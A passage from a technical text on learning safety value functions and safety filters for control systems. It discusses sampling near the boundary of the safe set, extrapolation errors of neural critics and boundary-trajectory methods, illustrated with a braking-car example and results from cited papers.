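Fixing a safe label on a single state rules out the spurious solution, and it rules out more if the state lies near the boundary. A safe label on a car parked 10 m from the wall is compatible with the 3 m rule, but moving that car to 10 cm from the wall contradicts the rule. Because no car may enter the safe set from outside, every moving car that could come to rest at 10 cm must then be safe too, and that includes every moving car with at least 10 cm to spare. One safe label near the boundary therefore rules out far more than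 any number of labels well away from it, provided that the equation holds at all states and actions. If the data contain no failure, labelling every state safe again fits each recorded transition.

Castellano and colleagues tested the idea on a pendulum that has to stay above the horizontal, with five possible torques. They supplied a small grid of known-safe states and actions near the upright position, and reported that this helped prevent collapse into the spurious solution. The learner then ran ten episodes at a time, choosing at random among the actions it currently labelled safe, and retrained the network until its labels were consistent across the whole data set. It had far fewer failures during training than a critic trained on the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues with γ = 0.9999. After training, choosing at random among the actions it labelled safe avoided failure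 in nearly every episode. The discounted critic matched this only with a high threshold, which left fewer actions to choose from.

The binary critic did better in this comparison, but that doesn't show its equation was the reason. The two learners explored differently, so they trained on different data, and only the binary method used known-safe examples. The system also has only two physical state variables, so consistency on sampled states is a much better guide to the states between them than it would be on a humanoid. A binary verdict also doesn't give the margin in metres, so a user cannot ask for half a metre more room.

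### When the guess is too cautious

Extrapolation is not always optimistic. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that just outside the training data, the predictions of networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, became almost perfectly linear along directions from the origin. A value that falls towards the boundary may therefore keep falling past zero, as it should. For the car, V* is linear in distance, so a critic with correct values on safe positions could in principle locate the boundary without any training data there.

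V* curves downwards as speed increases, so a critic that extrapolates in a straight line overestimates it. Suppose the critic is exact up to 3 m/s and linear from there. Its error at a higher speed v is (v − 3)²/4. It puts the boundary at 5.25 m instead of 6.25 m at 5 m/s, and at 6.75 m instead of 9 m at 6 m/s. Linear extrapolation is too cautious where the true value levels off or rises again. For example, if a robot has only approached an obstacle from one side, the value falls all the way to the obstacle, and a linear continuation would mark the free space behind it as unsafe. Extrapolation also depends on the network's activation function. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides of its data, although it might be expected to flatten on one side, as a single GELU unit does.

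Networks with high-dimensional inputs such as camera images may behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found on eight image and text data sets that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the best prediction that ignores the input, which for a critic trained with squared error is the average training target. Over the car's rectangle the average of V* is +2 m, although 30 per cent of the states are doomed, so a critic that predicted this average for every unfamiliar state would classify them all as safe. In tasks where few states are safe, like the blocked road studied by Feng and colleagues, the average may well be negative, and the same tendency would produce false unsafe verdicts. Kang and colleagues worked with fixed labels, whereas a bootstrapped critic computes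 its targets partly from its own predictions, so the average can change during training.

False unsafe verdicts can spread too. Wang and Zhang learn a safe set from recorded data. They start with all states that have not failed, and each round removes those from which the recorded actions rarely lead to a state still in the set. A state removed by mistake never returns, and its absence makes the states that lead to it more likely to be removed, whereas a state kept by mistake can still be removed later. To limit the damage, they keep any state from which the recording itself continues safely for long enough. But if the data contain no failures, the first round removes nothing, and the method counts every state as safe, as the constant critic did.

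In an ordinary critic, taking the maximum over actions usually stops an underestimate from spreading, because some other action scores higher. This works less well near the boundary, where few actions are safe. If the critic underrates hard braking for the car at 5 m/s with 5 cm to spare, and scores every other action correctly, it classifies the state as unsafe, and the error spreads to the states that lead to it. Pessimistic training deliberately lowers the scores of untried actions, which can cause such errors but reduces false verdicts of safety.

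## Deciding which part of the boundary needs data

Covering the whole boundary densely is impractical for most high-dimensional systems, but a safety filter may not need dense coverage everywhere. The filter uses the critic only in states that the system reaches, and only for the actions it evaluates there. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, worked out which errors can change a filter's behaviour when the task controller is known in advance.

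### The critical set

Their argument starts from the viability kernel, which is another name for the safe set, and the viable set, which contains every state-action pair that leads to a state in the kernel.

Let π(s) be the action that the task controller, also called the nominal policy, proposes in state s. The filter has a learned set K of permitted pairs and picks the permitted action closest to the proposal:

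F_K(s) = the action a closest to π(s) for which (s, a) is in K

If K were exactly the viable set, this rule would give the best safe policy F*, which alters each proposal no more than safety requires. The critical set contains the pairs (s, a) for which s is safe, a leads out of the safe set, and

|a − π(s)| ≤ |F*(s) − π(s)|

Critical actions are thus the unsafe ones at least as close to the proposal as the nearest safe action.

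The car in the earlier example, moving at 5 m/s with 5 cm to spare, must brake at 1.8 m/s² or more for the next tenth of a second to stay safe. If the driver proposes 1 m/s², the best safe policy brakes at 1.8, a change of 0.8. The critical rates run from 0.2 up to, but not including, 1.8. Coasting would also make it impossible to keep the car safe, but it is not critical because it is further from the proposal than 1.8 is, so the filter would never select it over 1.8.

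The theorem applies to any set K that is closed (it includes its edges) and contains the best safe policy. Such a K reproduces that policy exactly in every safe state if and only if it contains no critical pair. Since K contains F*(s), the filter chooses an action at least as close to the proposal as F*(s), and any such action is either safe or critical. If K contains no critical pair, the chosen action is safe, and no safe action is closer than F*(s). Conversely, if K contains a critical pair, the filter has an unsafe option that it ranks at least as high as the best safe one.

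K can therefore contain many unsafe pairs and omit most safe ones without affecting this controller. A set that must protect every controller can't contain any unsafe pairs, so designers usually prefer to underestimate the viable set.

### Why following the controller finds these errors

Massiani and colleagues conclude that a learner can explore greedily by following the nominal policy through the current filter, recording what happens and updating K. If K is too permissive in a way that changes behaviour, the filter eventually picks a critical action, and the learner records where it leads. Errors that never change the filter's choice may stay uncorrected, but they do no harm.

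Every critical action leads out of the safe set, so the learner discovers one by failing unless it can infer the danger from neighbouring samples.

Greedy exploration is also less effective against excessive caution. If K omits the best safe action, the filter picks another safe action, and the resulting data doesn't contradict K. The learner then has to generalise beyond the actions it has tried. The theorem also doesn't cover how the system reaches the states where the critical actions are. In the experiments below, each episode started from a random state within the current estimate of the safe set, so much of the state coverage came from the resets.

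### The hovership experiment

Massiani and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated hovering spacecraft with one state variable, its height, and one action, its thrust. The craft can change its thrust only once a second, so a crash can become unavoidable before it happens. The nominal policy was affine, so the proposed thrust was a constant plus a multiple of the height. K started as a small, cautious set around this policy, and the learner ran 20 episodes of at most ten steps.

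After 196 samples and four failures, the last in episode 15, the learned set still missed 43 per cent of the viable set. Yet the filtered actions differed from those of the best safe policy by only 2 per cent of the thrust range on average, and by 10 per cent at most. The set was accurate near the actions that the filter needed and inaccurate elsewhere, as the theorem allows.

In a second run, the nominal policy chose its thrust at random from the whole range. This made every unsafe action in a safe state critical, since the policy could propose any of them. After 197 samples, the learned set missed 9 per cent of the viable set.

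The two runs show that the nominal policy determines where the learned set becomes accurate. They are not evidence that a narrower target reduces the data needed, because the random policy recovered most of the viable set with almost the same number of samples. With one state variable and one action, there is little data to save, so any large saving would have to come in higher dimensions, which the experiment did not test.

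### Sampling where the learner is uncertain

The learner in both runs came from *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019), where the choice of samples did not depend on a task. The paper defines the safety measure of a state as the volume of actions that keep the system in the safe set. For the car at 5 m/s with 5 cm to spare, the measure is 0.2 out of a possible 2. A state-action pair receives the measure of the state it leads to.

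The learner estimates the measure with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty at every point. Only failures supply a true value, which is zero. Every other sample takes its value from the current estimate at the next state (bootstrapping). The learner keeps a conservative set of state-action pairs that are probably safe, and within that set it tries the action whose measure is most uncertain. This spreads samples across the viable set, whether or not a controller would visit those states.

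On a version of the hovership with a deliberately poor initial estimate, the learned set was close to the true one after 250 samples, with a failure rate of 8 per cent. On a model of a running robot with a springy leg, the learned set was nearly complete but conservative after 500 samples, with the same failure rate. The affine run had only four failures in 196 samples, but it started from a cautious set, so the comparison is weak evidence about which way of exploring is safer. Heim and colleagues recommend their method for systems whose failures are "costly but not critical". Their convergence result assumes unlimited random sampling and an optimistic initial estimate, which encourages failures, so in practice they give up the guarantee to reduce them.

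The running robot also shows that some parts of a boundary need more data than others. The learner located the edge of the viable set with few or no failures where the measure shrank gradually towards it, but had to sample many failures along one edge where the measure dropped abruptly.

A large safety measure does not guarantee much room to spare. At 5 m/s with 0.6 m to spare, the car can safely choose any braking rate for the next tenth of a second, so its measure is the full 2, the same as with 3 m to spare. If it coasts for that tenth of a second, it has 0.1 m left and its measure drops to 0.4. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, call an evaluation based on this measure myopic, because it ignores how many options the available actions leave for later. They also redefine the critical set as all unsafe actions in safe states, with no reference to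 a nominal policy. This is the critical set of the random policy, and it is the appropriate target when nobody knows which controller the filter will be used with.

### When the controller changes

Errors that the theorem permits for one controller can cause failures under another. Suppose the learned set for the driver who proposes 1 m/s² contains coasting at 5 m/s with 5 cm to spare. This entry is harmless for that driver, but if a new driver proposes to coast there, the filter allows it, and 0.1 s later the safety value is −0.45 m. Even with full braking from then on, the car hits the wall at 1.3 m/s.

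Many filters nevertheless rely on data from one controller. *CrossSafe* starts with recordings of the nominal controller alone, then runs the filter in about 80 per cent of episodes. The other episodes can still cross the boundary. Nakamura and colleagues fill half of the replay buffer with trajectories from the task policy and half with trajectories from the safety policy. They tested this mix on a robot arm that repeatedly lifted an open bag of sweets unsafely. When the critic was trained without the task policy's data, the filtered arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20 per cent of trials, more often than with the mix. Their method assumes that the task policy stays fixed while the critic trains.

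Data collected only with the safety policy can miss states that a task controller reaches. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) describes a filter meant to succeed 99 per cent of the time on a simulated hopping robot. The filter reduced failures but missed that target. The paper suggests this was because the nominal policy visited states unlike those in the training set, but the experiment did not test that explanation separately.

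When the task policy is still learning, the nominal policy keeps changing. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe acknowledge that the critical set moves with it, but leave open how much extra sampling this requires. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot's task policy through a learned filter, and keep old unsafe and near-boundary transitions to maintain coverage as the policy changes. They also sometimes run the safety policy during data collection, and train the filter on randomly drawn proposals as well as recorded ones. The random proposals prepare the filter for unfamiliar controllers, but the critic that evaluates them still depends on the recorded transitions.

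A filter that has to serve any controller must meet a much stricter requirement. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) define a perfect filter as one that, everywhere in the safe set, replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. They prove that a task policy trained behind such a filter never leaves the safe set and can perform as well as the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the filter exists. Building one requires the correct verdict on every state-action pair, because some controller will propose any pair that the filter misjudges. The 43 per cent gap in the hovership set would matter here too, because the missing pairs were safe and the filter would block actions that another controller might need. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear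 dynamical systems* (2018) warns more generally that safety tied to one policy may also be tied to one task.

### When the system changes

Covering the whole boundary does not help if the boundary moves. With worn brakes that manage only 1.5 m/s², the car at 5 m/s needs 8.33 m to stop instead of 6.25 m. At 7 m it can no longer stop in time, but a perfect critic for the old brakes still gives it a margin of 0.75 m. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) lists weaker actuators, larger disturbances and new obstacles as changes that shrink the safe set and can make states the critic correctly judged safe become unsafe. Changes that enlarge the safe set only make the old verdicts too cautious.

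Some methods recompute the value function on a grid while the system runs. One version first shrinks the estimated safe set until it is valid under the new conditions, and then expands it. Even so, when the change occurs, the system may already be in a state from which failure has become unavoidable. For a critic without a grid, the designer can train for the weakest brakes expected or make the braking limit an extra input. The extra input adds a dimension to the boundary, so covering it takes more data.

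Another way to narrow the work is to find where the value function is wrong, regardless of what the controller does. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) starts from an approximate value function and recomputes it only at grid states near its zero level set. If a state's value falls, the method also checks the neighbouring states, and it stops when no value near the boundary changes. The local update was 10 to 100 times faster than recomputing the whole grid. The method needs a model of the dynamics and a grid. It can only remove states from the initial safe set, so it corrects states wrongly labelled safe but not those wrongly labelled unsafe.

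### Choosing the target region

A designer should first list the controllers, starting states and operating conditions that the filter has to handle. The target region contains the states that the filtered system can reach in these cases and from which one more decision could cross the boundary. It also contains the doomed states just beyond the boundary. In this region, the data should cover the critical actions and the nearest safe action. If the filter switches to a safety policy instead of picking the nearest safe action, it needs correct scores only for the proposed action and the safety policy's action. If the controller is unknown or likely to change, the data should cover all actions along the whole boundary within the operating range.

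In both cases, some recordings have to continue from the target region to failure, or the bootstrapped targets there will rest on a guess.

Suppose the cautious driver, who brakes at 1 m/s² and aims to stop at the wall, never exceeds 4 m/s and may start braking up to half a second late. At 4 m/s, the driver should start braking 8 m from the wall but, with the longest delay, starts at 6 m. Without a filter, the car then crosses the boundary 2 m from the wall, at 2.8 m/s. With shorter delays or lower initial speeds, it crosses closer to the wall and more slowly, so the critic needs boundary data only up to 2.8 m/s. At ten decisions a second, coasting for one step at speed v reduces the safety value by 0.1v metres. A strip of that width on each side of the boundary, up to 2.8 m/s, covers 1.3 per cent of the car's state space, and a simulator can place training states there directly.

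The estimate depends on the assumption about the driver. If the delay can be a full second, the crossings extend to 4 m/s and the strip doubles in area. An arbitrary driver may start anywhere in the rectangle and propose any braking rate, so the strip has to follow the boundary to 9 m at 6 m/s. It then covers 6 per cent of the state space, and the data must span braking rates from 0 to 2 m/s² throughout the strip.

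## Placing training states near the boundary

Many simulators can start from any state the user specifies, so a designer can place the system near the boundary and try out actions there instead of waiting for a policy to reach it. But the designer does not yet know where the boundary is, because the critic is being trained to find it. Published methods sample around the critic's current estimate of the boundary, look for states where the sign of the critic's value is still uncertain, or compute boundary trajectories from the equations of motion.

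### The edge of failure is not the boundary

The designer supplies the failure margin ℓ, so the edge of the failure set, where ℓ = 0, is known without learning. It is easy to sample, but also easy to mistake for the boundary of the safe set. For the car, the edge of the failure set is the wall, p = 0, at any speed. The safe set's boundary is the curve p = v²/4, which touches the wall only at zero speed. If we draw states within 10 cm of the wall at random speeds up to 6 m/s, 13 per cent of them fall in the boundary band, all at less than 0.9 m/s. In nearly all the others, the car is about to hit the wall and can no longer avoid it.

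Samples at the wall are still useful even when the car can no longer avoid failure. The car fails within a step or two, so its training target soon reflects a measured margin rather than the critic's own estimate. The critic's estimates for states farther from the wall depend on these measurements.

In high dimensions, uniform sampling can miss the edge of a set even when the edge is known. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, study a system with 40 state variables, one of which influences the other 39. The task is to bring the variables close enough to zero, which requires the average square of the 39 to be below 0.0625. In uniformly drawn states that average is about 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so almost no samples land near the edge of the target. Lee and colleagues instead draw states so that ℓ is spread evenly over a chosen range.

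### Sampling around the critic's estimate

The simplest way to look for the true boundary is to start from the critic's current zero level set. We draw many candidate states, evaluate the critic on each, and keep those with values within a chosen distance of zero. We then run the simulator from these states and train the critic on the results. Training moves the level set, so we repeat the selection after some updates. With an accurate critic for the car, about 2 per cent of uniformly sampled candidates are kept, so collecting 4,096 states takes about 210,000 evaluations of the network but no simulation.

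Feng and colleagues, whose blocked-road task appeared earlier, give a complete recipe:

| Where the states come from | Share of each batch |
|---|---|
| Uniformly from the whole state space | 30% |
| Near the edge of the target | 15% |
| Near the edge of an obstacle | 15% |
| Near the current estimate of the boundary | 40% |

The last group comes from a buffer of 4,096 states in a band with a half-width of 0.1. The batch size is also 4,096, so an average batch contains about 1,640 states from the band. A task without a goal, like the braking car, has no target edge, so the 15 per cent allotted to that edge has to go elsewhere.

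The half-width needs adjusting for each problem. If it is measured in units of the value function, it depends on how the designer scaled ℓ. In the blocked-road task, Feng and colleagues multiply the distances to obstacles by ten, so a value of 0.1 corresponds to 1 cm. For the car, where ℓ is in metres, the same value corresponds to 10 cm.

Feng and colleagues' ablations do not show whether the percentages are optimal, because none of them varies the sampling mix. The ablations change or remove one component at a time: the time step, the source of the training targets, the extra penalty on false safes, or the division of the horizon among several networks. Some of these components matter a great deal. With a single network for the whole horizon, the success rate on the blocked road fell from 99.7 to 9.3 per cent. We can therefore infer little from the method's good results about what the band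 contributes.

Rejecting 98 per cent of candidates is practical for the car, but searching for the boundary is more efficient where the band is thinner. Lee and colleagues split recently visited states by the sign of the critic's score. They join a positive state to a negative one by a straight line, evaluate the critic at the midpoint, keep the half on which the sign changes, and repeat. If the two states are 10 m apart, seven halvings locate the crossing to within 8 cm. The search needs no dynamics model, but the midpoint must be a meaningful state. The midpoint between two orientations, for example, may have to be rescaled before it describes an orientation.

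In their two larger problems, a quadrotor with 13 state variables and the 40-variable system, Lee and colleagues started 42 per cent of their simulated runs from these boundary points, 28 per cent from visited states and 30 per cent from uniformly sampled ones. They rebuilt the pool of boundary points every 500 updates. In their smallest problem, a drone moving vertically between floor and ceiling, they used no boundary points, and only 0.06 per cent of the states the network classified as safe went on to fail. With three state variables, one of them constant, ordinary sampling was evidently dense enough. Their main experiments varied the learning rate but not this mix of starting points, so they do not show how much the boundary points help in the larger problems.

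### When the estimate is in the wrong place

Sampling around the critic's estimate of the boundary is circular, because if its zero level set is in the wrong place, the extra samples will be too, and they may not reveal the error.

Suppose the car's critic outputs V* + 1.5 everywhere. At 5 m/s, its boundary is at 4.75 m instead of 6.25 m, and every state in the sampled band is doomed, with a true value of about −1.5. As with the critic that scored everything 0.5 m too high, the one-step undiscounted target in this band equals the current output, except within 10 cm of the wall. Training on more states from the band therefore corrects almost none of the error.

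The correction has to start at speeds below 2.45 m/s, where the inflated score is higher than the failure margin p. A target can never exceed the margin, so training on these states pulls the score down. They make up 41 per cent of the rectangle, but band sampling almost never selects them because the critic scores nearly all of them well above zero. Uniform sampling does include them, as does sampling near the wall. Once the slow states have correct values, bootstrapping can carry the correction to faster ones. A car braking from 5 m/s takes 13 steps of 0.1 seconds to slow to 2.45 m/s, so the correction has to cross about 13 transitions.

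This is a good reason to keep a share of uniform samples. Lee and colleagues give a similar reason, that uniform samples keep the value function constrained away from the boundary. They don't correct every error, though. If the critic outputs V* − 1.5, the undiscounted target equals the output at every state, so no placement of samples can reveal the error. As with the 3 m rule discussed earlier, pushing the values up requires a known-safe label or some discounting.

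Targets built from longer runs help with false safes, because a run from a misplaced band state can reach the failure. At 4.75 m and 5 m/s, a car under full braking passes the wall at step 13. A target built from 13 or more recorded margins therefore includes a negative one, whatever the critic outputs. For the quadrotor, Lee and colleagues follow each run for up to 80 integration steps and train on the lower of two targets, one from the run alone and one that also uses the current network's estimate. Feng and colleagues use at most five steps in their main training phase and longer runs in a later correction phase.

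Both methods also reduce the circularity by training backwards from the end of a finite horizon. With no time left, the safety value is just ℓ, so the first boundary is the known edge of failure. Each earlier moment moves it a little. For the car at 5 m/s, the boundary with time H remaining lies at 5H − H² metres, up to the 2.5 seconds that the car needs to stop:

| Time remaining | Boundary at 5 m/s |
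|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.25 m |
| 1 s | 4 m |
| 2 s | 6 m |
| 2.5 s or more | 6.25 m |

Lee and colleagues use time steps of 0.02 s. On the car, a step of that size would move this boundary by just under 0.1 m, so a band with a half-width of 0.1 m around the old boundary would still contain the new one. An ordinary discounted critic has no such sequence of boundaries, and its first zero level set could be anywhere. Raising γ gradually might have a similar effect, since it also moves the car's apparent boundary outwards, but this would need testing.

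Another option is to sample where the critic appears to be making errors. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, tested a standard scheme of this kind on networks trained to satisfy the differential equation for the safety value. It draws a state with a probability proportional to

(residual at the state) / (average residual) + 1

where the added 1 makes half of all samples uniform. The scheme did slightly better than uniform sampling on a small drone problem but much worse on a racing car with seven state variables. There, the overlap between the predicted safe set and the set that the learned controller kept safe fell from 0.70 to 0.42. (Overlap here means the volume that two sets share divided by the volume that they cover together.) A large residual does not necessarily mark the states that matter, and a misplaced boundary can have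 none.

Park and Tu's method draws starting states uniformly, simulates forwards using actions derived from the current value function plus a little noise, and trains on the states along the way. On the 40-variable system, this reduced the relative error from 1.77 to 0.10. On the racing car, the overlap rose only from 0.70 to 0.74. Park and Tu suspect that small errors in the simulated motion put the samples in the wrong places. Moving stray states back into the permitted range piled samples up at its limits, and discarding the stray states instead left too many samples near the starting states. Anyone who generates boundary states by simulation should therefore check where those states end up as well as how many there are.

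### Sampling where the sign is uncertain

A band around zero selects states with a low score even if the critic knows them well, and passes over a high score that is little more than a guess. The straddle rule, a heuristic from active learning, takes both the score and its uncertainty into account. If μ(s) is the estimated value of a state and σ(s) the standard deviation of that estimate, the rule samples the state with the highest

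1.96 σ(s) − |μ(s)|

The result is positive when the approximate 95 per cent interval around the estimate includes zero, so that the sign is in doubt. A neural critic does not supply σ by itself. The usual substitute is to train several critics from different random weights and measure how far their outputs differ. Here are three states of the car, with invented estimates:

| State | μ | σ | Straddle score |
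|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 m, 5 m/s | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 5 m, 5 m/s | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.26 |
| 10 m, 1 m/s | 9.7 | 0.9 | −7.94 |

Band sampling with a half-width of 0.1 would choose the first state, which the critic has already learned. The straddle rule would choose the second, which the critic wrongly classifies as safe. The critic is just as uncertain about the third state, but even a large error there would not change the sign of the value. Heim and colleagues sampled where their safety measure was most uncertain, and that rule would not favor the second state over the third.

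Active level-set estimation turns the same idea into a procedure with a stopping rule. Each state has an interval from a lower limit L(s) to an upper limit U(s), which starts as μ(s) ± κσ(s) for some constant κ. After every new measurement, the procedure recomputes the interval and keeps only its overlap with the previous one. A state counts as safe once L(s) > −ε and as unsafe once U(s) < ε, where ε is the tolerated error. Among the states still undecided, the next sample goes to the one with the highest ambiguity

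a(s) = min{ U(s), −L(s) }

and the procedure stops when none are left. In the first round, with κ = 1.96, the ambiguity equals the straddle score. For a safety filter, it makes sense to drop the tolerance on one side and count a state as safe only when L(s) > 0.

The guarantees for this procedure assume that the intervals contain the true values and that sampling a state returns a possibly noisy measurement of the function. Neither assumption holds for an ordinary safety critic. Critics trained on the same data can make the same error, and then σ is small where a sample would be most valuable. Because the intervals can only shrink, an early error would also be permanent. The second assumption fails because one simulated step from a state gives ℓ(s) and the next state, but not V*(s).

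A longer simulation can supply the missing measurement. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, estimate the value of a state by trying many random action sequences and keeping the one whose lowest margin is highest. They then vary that sequence and repeat. Because the best sequence so far stays among the candidates, the estimate never gets worse. The same run also gives a value for each state along it, which is the lowest margin from that state onward. They draw the states to be labelled uniformly, but a designer could instead choose them by the straddle rule.

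Such a label is certain to be right only if the simulated run stays safe for ever. If the run fails, a better run may still exist. For example, from 5 m at 4 m/s, a policy that brakes at only 1.5 m/s² ends 0.33 m beyond the wall, although the true value is +1. Stopping the simulation too early can also cause an unsafe state to be labelled safe. After one second of full braking from 5 m and 5 m/s, the car is still a metre short of the wall, but it can't stop before hitting it.

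### Sampling between two barriers

A designer can also enclose the boundary between a strict estimate of the safe set and a lenient one, and sample the states on which they disagree. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, do this with barrier certificates, which are functions that are non-negative on the states they certify as safe. First, they train a policy together with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation into a short vector z and can generate new observations from such vectors. From simulated trajectories they then fit two linear barriers,

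B₁(z) = w₁ · z + b₁ and B₂(z) = w₂ · z + b₂

The strict barrier B₁ allows a low probability ε₁ of violating the safety constraint, and the lenient barrier B₂ allows a higher probability ε₂. In a second training phase, the policy also trains on states that the autoencoder generates from the region between the two barriers, where B₂(z) ≥ 0 but B₁(z) < 0. The longer version of the paper, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, calls these states "tentatively unsafe".

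On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the two probabilities were 0.11 and 0.41 after the first phase and 0.09 and 0.18 after the second. On a cart balancing a pole, they fell from 0.21 and 0.48 to 0.10 and 0.15. With ordinary training throughout, they ended at 0.20 and 0.45 for the robot and 0.21 and 0.43 for the cart. Another method, which trains against deliberately difficult conditions, came closer to the second-phase results, with 0.09 and 0.24 for the robot and 0.10 and 0.19 for the cart.

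These figures do not measure how well the method finds the boundary of V*. The barriers describe the states from which a particular policy stays safe, and the second phase changes that policy, so the gap may narrow because the policy has become safer rather than because the estimate has become more precise. Prashant and Easwaran also assume that the strict region lies inside the lenient one. For two linear barriers, this is true over the whole space of z only if their edges are parallel, though it may well hold where the data lie. Since the autoencoder learns from states the policy has encountered, it is unlikely to generate many states from regions the policy has never been near.

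For a system with known physics, simple bounds can enclose the boundary without a learned estimate. Suppose we know only that the car's maximum braking rate is between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². Then every state with p ≥ v²/3 is certainly safe, and every state with p < v²/5 is certainly unsafe. At 5 m/s, the undecided positions run from 5 m to 8.33 m. Undecided states make up 15 per cent of the whole rectangle, and 11 per cent of them lie in the boundary band, compared with 2 per cent of all states. Sampling from the undecided states doesn't use the critic, so the critic's errors cannot misplace the samples.

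### Computing boundary trajectories

If the equations of motion are available, we can compute trajectories that run along the boundary. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* uses the observation that a barely safe trajectory touches the edge of the failure set without crossing it. When it makes contact, the safety margin is zero and is no longer falling.

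Pontryagin's maximum principle is a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory must satisfy. It attaches to the state s a second vector λ, the costate, which here measures how much a small change in each state variable would affect the margin at the point of contact. If contact occurs at time T, the terminal conditions are

ℓ(s_T) = 0

λ_T = ∇ℓ(s_T)

λ_T · ṡ_T = 0

The first puts the system on the edge of failure. The second points the costate in the direction in which the margin grows fastest, at right angles to the edge. The third requires the system to be moving along the edge at that moment and not through it. Before contact, the action at each instant is the one that maximises λ · ṡ, and the costate changes according to

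λ̇ = −(∂ṡ/∂s)ᵀ λ

The third condition comes from the problem of reaching the edge of failure in the shortest time. For that problem, the maximum principle allows λ_T · ṡ_T to be either 1 or 0. If it is 1, the system is moving across the edge, and no smooth continuation of the action can keep it from crossing. For a trajectory that only touches the edge, λ_T · ṡ_T must therefore be 0.

The method draws random starting states and uses gradient descent to turn each into a contact point that satisfies the terminal conditions. It then integrates the equations for s and λ backwards in time and collects the states along each trajectory as samples.

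On the car, the calculation takes a few lines. The state is (p, v), with ṗ = −v and v̇ = −b for a braking rate b between 0 and 2 m/s². The first terminal condition gives p = 0. Since ℓ = p, the second gives λ = (1, 0). The third becomes −v = 0, so the only contact point is the wall at standstill. Going backwards, the first component of λ stays at 1, while the second is −τ at a time τ before contact. The part of λ · ṡ that depends on braking is then τb, which is largest at b = 2. Full braking is therefore the boundary action, as expected. Integrating it backwards gives

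v = 2τ and p = τ²

and eliminating τ gives p = v²/4, the exact boundary. Three seconds of backward integration reach 9 m and 6 m/s. At ten samples a second, that is 30 states spaced 0.2 m/s apart, and they cover the fast end of the boundary just as densely as the slow end. If we shift each position by a random amount of up to 10 cm either way, every sample lies in the boundary band and about half are doomed.

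The method assumes that the dynamics are smooth and that the action enters them linearly. The edge of failure must be a smooth surface with a nonzero gradient at the contact point, which excludes corners where two constraints meet. The trajectory must be safe until contact, and some smooth continuation of the action must keep it safe for at least a short time afterwards. To guarantee a unique formula for the best action, the paper also assumes that the set of actions is strictly convex and that there are as many independent actions as state variables. The braking car fails the second of these conditions because it has one action for two state variables. The paper's racing car fails both. It has two actions for eight physical state variables, and because each action has its own limits, the set of actions is a rectangle, which is not strictly convex. The paper therefore uses a software library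 with looser requirements.

The tangency condition does not cover the boundary trajectories of every system. A vehicle that can change its velocity instantly, for example, could drive straight at the wall and reverse at the last moment. The paper suggests that uniform sampling around the edge of failure may work well for such a system, since its safe set extends up to that edge.

The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. A computed trajectory may hit another obstacle earlier, or a better manoeuvre may exist, which would make its states safer than they seem. Each candidate is therefore worth simulating forwards again before use. If the system remains safe after contact, every state on the trajectory has a safety value of at least zero.

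The car needs only one boundary trajectory because its boundary is a curve. With n state variables, the boundary has n − 1 dimensions and the set of contact points has n − 2. The racing car has eight physical variables, so the method must choose contact points from a six-dimensional set. It avoids wasting samples far from the boundary, but it still has to cover a large surface, and the contact points found by gradient descent may not be evenly spread.

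### The racing-car experiment

The same paper tested these samples on a model of a car driving at the limit of its tyres' grip. The track was an oval with 20 m straights and bends of 12 m radius, and the failure margin was 3 m minus the car's distance from the centre line. The paper compared boundary samples from the maximum principle with those from what it calls uniform boundary sampling, apparently around the edge of the track. In both cases, 60 per cent of the samples were boundary samples and 40 per cent came from the interior of the safe set. Noise of up to 10 cm in lateral position put samples on both sides of the boundary. Each configuration was trained four times with different random seeds.

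After 30,000 training epochs, the maximum-principle samples reduced the failure rate from 0.66 to 0.30 for networks with two hidden layers, and from 0.50 to 0.45 for networks with three. With longer training, the gap between networks trained with and without the samples narrowed, and the failure rate fell as low as 0.08. The gap widened again at longer time horizons. For three-layer networks trained for 70,000 epochs, the samples reduced the failure rate from 0.35 to 0.16 at a horizon of 4.5 seconds, and from 0.47 to 0.36 at 6 seconds.

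The paper also measured the overlap between each learned safe set and a reference set:

| Network and training | Maximum principle | Uniform boundary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 30,000 epochs | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Two layers, 70,000 epochs | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Three layers, 30,000 epochs | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Three layers, 70,000 epochs | 0.75 | 0.72 |

A larger network and longer training made up for most of the difference between sampling methods, but adding more uniform samples did not. At 50,000 epochs, doubling the uniformly sampled data from 30,000 to 60,000 samples raised the overlap only from 0.46 to 0.51 with two layers, and lowered it from 0.65 to 0.57 with three. In the one example the paper plots, a two-layer network at 10.5 m/s, uniform sampling produced a safe set that was too large, meaning it labeled some unsafe states as safe.

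If the uniform samples did lie around the edge of the track, the braking car example suggests why they were less useful. A fast car about to leave the track usually can't be kept on it, because the mistake came earlier, when it approached the bend too fast. Backward integration leads to those earlier states.

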